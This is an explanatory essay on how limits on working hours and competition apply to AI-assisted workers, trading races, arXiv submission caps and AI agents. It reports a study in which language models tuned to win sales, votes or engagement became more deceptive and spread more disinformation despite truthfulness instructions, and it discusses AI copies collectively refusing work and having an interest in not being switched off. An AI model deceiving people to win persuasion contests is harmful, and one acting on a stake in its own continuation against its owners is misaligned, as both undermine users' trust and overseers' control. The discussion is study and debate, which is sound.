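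So far, there is little sign that workers who use AI work shorter hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied time-use diaries that Americans kept between 2004 and 2023. Over that period, people in occupations more exposed to AI began to work longer hours and have less leisure, including after the release of ChatGPT. In *Harvard Business Review*, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye (2026) reported on their eight-month study of an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without being asked.

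Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no such change in Denmark. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records and ruled out an average effect of more than 1 percent on pay or recorded hours. Users said AI saved them about 3 percent of their time. These findings may not conflict with the American ones, since time spent answering messages at ten in the evening may appear in a diary but not on a payslip. Danish workers may also be better able to refuse extra work. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, so they are a poor guide to the effects of present systems.

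Jiang and colleagues found that the link with longer hours was stronger where workers and firms faced more competition. This would fit with people competing with each other, perhaps to show that they are keen, as young lawyers may do. But AI also makes an hour of work more productive, which gives an employer a reason to want more hours even from a worker with no rivals, and some of the technology company's employees may have enjoyed being able to do more. Questions like those the students answered about TikTok could help distinguish between these explanations.

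Even if it is a race, a limit on hours might not end it. An employee who has to stop at six can still run more AI tools at once before then, much as truckers drove faster when their hours were limited. Limits on how employers measure and punish slow work may do more. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes contracts that protect American telephone workers from discipline for missing certain time targets. At Deutsche Telekom in Germany, agreements restrict supervisors' access to data on individual performance, and call-centre staff can choose whether to use an AI assistant, which most do. Managers there reported better service and fewer repeat calls, so the company may have gained as well, though this is the firm's own account, and a union employee co-wrote the brief.

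### Whom do Hollywood's AI terms protect?

In 2023, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike and won some of the first detailed limits on generative AI at work. Their three-year contracts bound all the major studios, so a studio could accept the limits without fearing that its main rivals would ignore them.

The writers' contract restricted AI-generated scripts and required studios to disclose AI-generated material. Writers could choose whether to use AI, but needed the studio's consent to use it. Under the contract, text written by AI did not count as source material. This removed much of a studio's reason to generate a rough draft and pay a writer the lower rewrite fee to fix it.

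The actors' contract covered digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. Studios needed consent to make and use them, and had to pay. They also could not use replicas of background actors to fill the minimum number of places the contract reserved for real people.

Requiring consent does not by itself stop actors from competing for work by agreeing to be copied. If a studio prefers to hire people who agree, an unknown actor may do so for fear of losing the part to someone who will. A fixed payment helps, because an actor then cannot also offer the copy for free. The places reserved for background actors help more, since no individual can give them away. Writers may face similar pressure. A studio cannot make them use AI, but if some use it to finish in half the time, others may feel they have to do the same.

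Established writers and actors are the clearest beneficiaries. The contracts do not bind amateurs, foreign producers or companies that have no agreement with the unions, all of which can use AI to make films more cheaply. If audiences accept those films, the studios and their employees will lose work. Other union contracts go further in reserving work for members. According to Equitable Growth, some newspaper contracts forbid job cuts caused by AI and let only journalists do journalism, while a contract for film and theatre crews stops employers from outsourcing AI work to people outside the union. The parcel company UPS agreed that until 2028 it would not introduce technology that would eliminate large parts of its workforce, but its competitors made no such promise. Deutsche Telekom has to automate subcontractors' work before that of its own staff.

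That last rule lends weight to an objection in *Cartels With Benefits* (Abbott 2026), which argues that when unions in general raise the cost of labour, employers hire fewer people and charge customers more. Members keep well-paid jobs, while people who cannot get one compete for worse jobs elsewhere. The paper cites a review of 147 studies, which found that powerful unions can win short-term gains but contribute to slower growth in employment and investment. In Hollywood, the losers could include a newcomer who might have made a first film for a studio with AI and a small crew, or viewers who would have liked more films at lower prices. American hours laws similarly shielded some men from competition with women.

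But Abbott's argument is weaker where employers have the power to hold pay down. A few large studios buy most scripts, so a writer who refuses their terms has few other buyers. If a studio has been paying writers less than their work is worth, a better contract need not reduce the number it hires. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that the best AI policy for workers is to strengthen their bargaining position.

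The objection also fits some of the terms much better than others. Requiring consent before a studio copies an actor's face doesn't hurt newcomers, because it protects them too. Reserving a number of places for background actors saves jobs that a studio might otherwise cut, but it adds to the cost of every crowd scene. To find out whom these terms have hurt, researchers would need to compare how many first-time writers and actors the studios hired before and after 2023. They would also need to account for the strikes and the end of the streaming boom, which reduced the number of productions in the same years.

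## What changes when the limit falls on AI agents?

Hollywood's actors could say what they wanted from a limit on AI and strike to get it. An AI agent, by contrast, works for a person or firm, called its principal, and the principal's gain or loss is usually the one that counts. Economists can already study whether limits on agents help principals, because trading programs have raced each other on stock exchanges for years. Whether a limit could also help the agents depends on whether an AI system can have interests.

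### A race to trade first

Firms that trade on an exchange post offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Suppose one firm's program offers to sell a share in London for £10, and a related price in Chicago then jumps, so the share is worth more than £10. The program tries to withdraw its offer while rival programs try to buy at the old price. They all receive the news at almost the same moment, but the exchange processes messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so the fastest program wins.

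Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, describe how firms trade faster by using microwave links between cities, putting their trading programs directly into hardware and renting space beside the exchange's machines. People usually measured the race in thousandths of a second around 2010, and now measure it in millionths and even billionths.

Suppose five equally fast firms compete, and an outdated offer is worth £2 to whoever catches it. The firm that posted the offer has a one in five chance of withdrawing it in time, so it loses £1.60 on average. Chasing another firm's offer earns £0.40 on average. A firm will therefore post offers only if ordinary investors pay it £2, enough to cover the £1.60 loss and the £0.40 it could have earned by chasing. Investors pay this through a wider gap between the firm's buying and selling prices. Each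 of the five firms then receives £0.40 on average, all of it from investors. If speed works like effort in the four-firm market, each firm spends £0.32 of that on speed and keeps £0.08.

| For each race | Each trading firm keeps | Investors pay |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | £0.08 | £2.00 |
| **A cap that halves spending on speed** | £0.24 | £2.00 |
| **A rule that removes the prize** | £0.00 | £0.00 |

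The cap helps the firms it restricts but not investors, who still pay for the race. Removing the prize saves investors £2, but each firm loses the small amount it had kept.

Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), proposed a way to remove the reward for being slightly faster than other traders. An exchange would collect orders and match them at a single price in an auction held, say, every tenth of a second. A firm ten millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if news broke in the last ten millionths of a second before an auction, about one time in 10,000. Otherwise the firm with the outdated offer would have time to withdraw it. If it didn't, its rivals would have to outbid one another for the shares, and the price would rise towards the shares' new value.

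### How much is the race worth?

Ordinary market data record only the winner of a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message that firms exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy or to withdraw an offer. The researchers could identify a race when one firm succeeded and others failed at almost the same instant.

The researchers counted 537 races a day in the average large British share, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading in these shares. They extrapolated from London to estimate that about $5 billion a year was at stake on the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

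Investors would gain if firms could no longer profit from being faster. The races cost investors about £53 on a £1 million trade, out of a total trading cost of a little over £300, so ending them would cut that total by 17 percent. Slower firms that post offers would gain too. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. They did about 80 percent of the trading against outdated offers but had posted only 42 percent of those offers, so the other firms mostly lost money to them.

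It is harder to tell whether the six would also lose, because the $5 billion prize is counted before spending on microwave links and engineers. If they spend nearly all of it on speed, they would hardly miss it. But the fastest firms probably expect to lose from a limit. Unlike the Staffordshire potters, they have not asked to be limited. The head of a lobby group for fast traders called widespread races of this kind "a myth", and Aquilina and colleagues think the winners have a strong incentive to keep the market as it is.

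The 17 percent is calculated from a market without batch auctions, so it is not a measured effect of adopting them. Some exchanges have tried a simpler remedy, a short delay on messages. If the delay applies equally to every message, the fastest firm's messages still arrive first. A delay protects a firm that has posted an offer only if the firm can withdraw the offer without waiting. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay that some orders could avoid. Chen, Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast firms posting offers there gained, while trading conditions worsened in the wider market. Those firms could watch trades on other exchanges and withdraw their offers before a delayed order arrived.

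A law requiring AI agents to pause before they act could fail in two ways. If every shopping agent had to wait one second before buying a concert ticket, the same agents would win as before, and any agent the law didn't cover would beat them all. Stock trading has a similar coverage problem. The United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other places to trade the same shares, so if one exchange slows its own customers, traders can still compete on speed everywhere else.

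### Agents that compete for attention

Agents also compete to persuade people, which can make them less honest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings and measured what else changed.

| What the model was competing for | Gain | What else rose |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 6.3 percent more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0 percent |
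| **Votes** | 4.9 percent larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3 percent, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5 percent |
| **Engagement on social media** | 7.5 percent more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6 percent, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3 percent |

Disinformation on social media nearly tripled, but it could still be a small share of all posts if it was rare to begin with. The audiences were simulated, and real customers may be better or worse at spotting a lie.

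The election result comes closest to Mill's example, because vote shares always add up to 100 percent. A candidate might gain share by tuning a model when the opponent does not, but they cannot both gain. If both tune equally well, each gets roughly the same share as before, but both have paid for the tuning and the campaign is more dishonest. A rule that stopped both would save them that money. Most of the benefit would go to voters, though, and a candidate whose team was better at tuning models would lose from the rule, as the efficient firm did under the effort cap.

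Sellers have more to gain from a shared limit if buyers cannot tell which agents are lying, just as the garages' customers could not judge a repair. But a tuned model may sometimes attract new customers by describing a product well, and a limit that prevented this would shrink the market.

A rule would have to apply to what the agents write. El and Zou found that the models became more deceptive even when instructed to stay truthful, so a law that only required companies to instruct their agents to be honest would be easy to obey and might change little. Checking a large sample of messages would be more effective but would cost more, and any fixed cost would again burden small companies most.

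### Two papers a month

In October 2026, arXiv, a free website where researchers share papers before a journal has reviewed them, began limiting how many papers each person could submit. The limit tested whether a cap per person can hold back work that AI has made easy to produce. Volunteer moderators check each submission. Announcing the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that people could once write papers only so fast, and moderators had to restrain only the few who submitted well above that rate. AI removed that natural limit. The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from its staff and moderators.

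Under the new policy, each submitter may send up to two papers a calendar month and have up to three under way at once. Boboris called it a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation tools and worked out new rules for authors who use AI. Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

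These authors share the moderators' limited time, so a cap could in principle help even some of those it restricts. Suppose a researcher has three papers ready, and each would wait 21 days for a moderator. If the cap cut the wait to three days but delayed submission of the third paper by a month, the combined wait would fall from 63 days to 39. If the original wait were only ten days per paper, the cap would raise the combined wait from 30 days to 39. An author with one or two papers would wait less in either case.

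Submissions did not fall after the cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October, up 4.4 percent from September, compared with an average monthly rise of 2.8 percent over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, since submissions might have risen even faster without the cap, and conference deadlines can shift papers between months. The total also does not show whether moderators received fewer bad papers from the same people.

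A cap like this might do little. If every submitter used the full allowance, 21,076 people could have sent all of October's papers, and many papers have several authors who could each submit. The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get round the limit by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that a paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless papers for sale, can do the same.

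Avasthi argues that the burden falls instead on a laboratory that finishes three papers together after two years of work, or a student who wants to post several thesis chapters. Someone who writes alone has no co-author to submit for them. A rejected paper also counts towards the limit, so one moderator's mistake can use up half an author's monthly allowance. The cap covers every subject, although submissions in the AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years. Avasthi gives examples of authors who could lose out but doesn't show how many do, and most of those authors could still post their papers a month later.

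ICLR, a large AI conference, chose a different design for 2027. It limited each author to 20 papers, and anyone who had never published at a major conference in AI or a related field to one. Counting papers by author makes the limit harder to evade by changing the submitter, and the stricter limit for newcomers makes it less useful to invent new names. But an established researcher can submit twenty times as many papers as a newcomer. If the limits give reviewers more time for each paper, part of the benefit to established researchers comes from keeping out newcomers' papers.

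### Why a working day does not fit an agent

Mill's nine-hours law would have worked because each worker has only one working day to offer. A firm can run more copies of an AI agent whenever it has the computing power, so a limit on each copy may restrict nobody. This is a deduction from how software works, and no researcher has measured the effect of such a limit.

The total work that a firm gets from its agents is

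*W* = *nhr*,

where *n* is the number of copies, *h* is the hours each one runs in a day and *r* is how much it does in an hour. A firm with ten agents that run around the clock gets 240 agent-hours a day. If the law limits each agent to eight hours, the firm can run 30 copies in three shifts and still get 240. A limit on *r* fails in the same way. If each agent may send only one message a minute, a firm that wants to send 60 a minute can run 60 copies.

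British mill owners who used relays, and potteries that took on more children to work in turns, had to find and pay people, each of whom still worked a shorter day. A firm that runs extra copies of an AI agent pays almost nothing beyond the computing time it was already buying, and the principal's own position doesn't change.

The four-firm market shows why a limit with this gap cannot help principals. Suppose the firms' effort consists of running agents. A cap on each firm's total spending would still help them all, but a cap on each agent's hours would not, because each firm could run more copies. Making agents more expensive to run would not help either. If the extra copies raised the cost of each unit of work by 10 percent, each firm would buy about 9 percent less work but spend exactly as much as before, so its profit would not rise.

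| Limit | How a firm could avoid it | What it still restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **Eight hours a day for each agent** | Run three copies in shifts | Almost nothing |
| **One action a second for each agent** | Run more copies at once | Almost nothing, unless the task cannot be divided |
| **Ten agents for each firm** | Use faster agents, or set up another firm | The number of agents, not their work |
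| **Total actions for each firm** | Act through another firm | Submissions, messages or orders |
| **Total computing power for each firm** | Buy finished work from another firm | Spending on the race |

Only a limit on a principal's total use removes the advantage of copying agents. It can count either what the agents do or the computing power they use. If better software let agents do twice as much with the same computing power, a cap on computing power would still save competing firms money, because each would double its output and none would gain on the others. But people who had to read the agents' messages would receive twice as many. A website that wants to protect its moderators should therefore limit submissions, while firms that want to stop overspending would do better with a cap on computing power.

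Either kind of cap requires the authorities to know who the principal is. A company can get around a cap by creating ten subsidiaries, and an author can do so by asking ten friends to submit. A regulator could start with cloud providers' bills for computing time, but it would still have to work out which customers belonged together. New principals can also enter and take part of the gain, as new drivers did in Seattle. If the cap covered agents but not the people they compete with, a firm that relied on agents could lose customers to one that employed people, much as some American women feared losing jobs to men when hours laws covered only women.

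Rules that remove the reward for speed can make this problem worse. A concert hall could accept ticket requests for an hour and then draw lots, so a faster agent would have no advantage. But an agent that sent a thousand requests would have a thousand chances. The hall would have to allow one request per customer and check each customer's identity.

### Could a minimum help the agents themselves?

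A rule can benefit an AI agent only if something can go well or badly for it, which is doubtful for any current system. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can describe boredom or pain convincingly whether or not they feel anything. Developers also train them in how to answer questions about themselves. Scientists have no agreed theory of which physical processes produce experience, so no test can settle the matter. Unlike the hockey players' secret vote, which was good evidence of what they wanted, a vote among AI agents might show only how a company had trained them.

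If some AI systems have interests, now or later, competition could harm them. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson made the basic argument about emulations, imagined computer copies of human brains. As long as one more copy earns more than it costs to run, somebody has a reason to make it. Each new copy competes with the others and lowers what they all earn, until a copy earns just enough to pay for its hardware and power. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a similar concern about digital minds in general, because such minds could multiply much faster than people.

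Today's AI agents receive no wages, but an owner could still spend money on their welfare. If agents could suffer, an owner might have to give them less distressing tasks or let them stop, and owners who didn't pay for this could undercut those who did. A minimum standard for all owners would remove that advantage, as the law on fencing machinery did among mill owners.

Suppose an agent costs $1 an hour to run, and the *n*th copy brings in 10 − *n*/100 dollars an hour. Firms will run 900 copies, since the 900th brings in exactly $1. If a law requires better conditions that cost another $2 an hour per copy, firms will run only 700 copies, all with better conditions, and the other 200 will never run. If customers would pay at most $2.50 an hour for any copy's work, firms would run no copies under the same law. The number of copies that get better conditions and the number that never run therefore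 depend on what customers will pay.

It is hard to say whether the rule harms the 200. A worker who loses a job because of a minimum wage still exists, so we can compare the old job with whatever the worker finds next. A copy that never runs has no alternative to compare, because it never exists to be worse off. Some views in population ethics, the part of philosophy that deals with how many beings should exist, therefore hold that it suffers no harm. Another view holds that a world with less total well-being is worse, regardless of who would have enjoyed it.

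These views can lead to different conclusions about a law. Suppose each copy's life is worth 1 without the minimum and 1.2 with it. The 700 copies that run under the minimum are better off, but because there are 200 fewer of them, total well-being falls from 900 to 840. If each life were worth 2 under the minimum, the total would rise to 1,400 and the law would be an improvement on both views. If running under the old conditions were worse than not running at all, having fewer copies in those conditions would be better on both views.

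A copy that is already running is more like the dismissed worker. If it has an interest in continuing, a rule that leads its owner to switch it off may harm it, though the owner could save it and start it again later. An hours limit lets a person rest and come back, but it might not protect an agent, because a firm could delete the agent after eight hours and start a fresh copy. Whether that would end a life or only interrupt one depends on whether the agent that matters is the running copy or the model behind it, and philosophers disagree about how to count such agents.

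Agents that could refuse work might not need a law to hold out for better terms, because copies of one model tend to respond alike. If one refused bad conditions, the others probably would too. Mill's workers had no such assurance about each other. But a firm could switch to another model or train the refusal away, and the agents would then need what Mill's workers needed, a rule that also covered their competitors.

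Doubt about whether agents have interests matters less when a protection costs little. If letting agents end abusive conversations added one cent an hour to the cost of running each copy, firms in the example would run 899 copies instead of 900.
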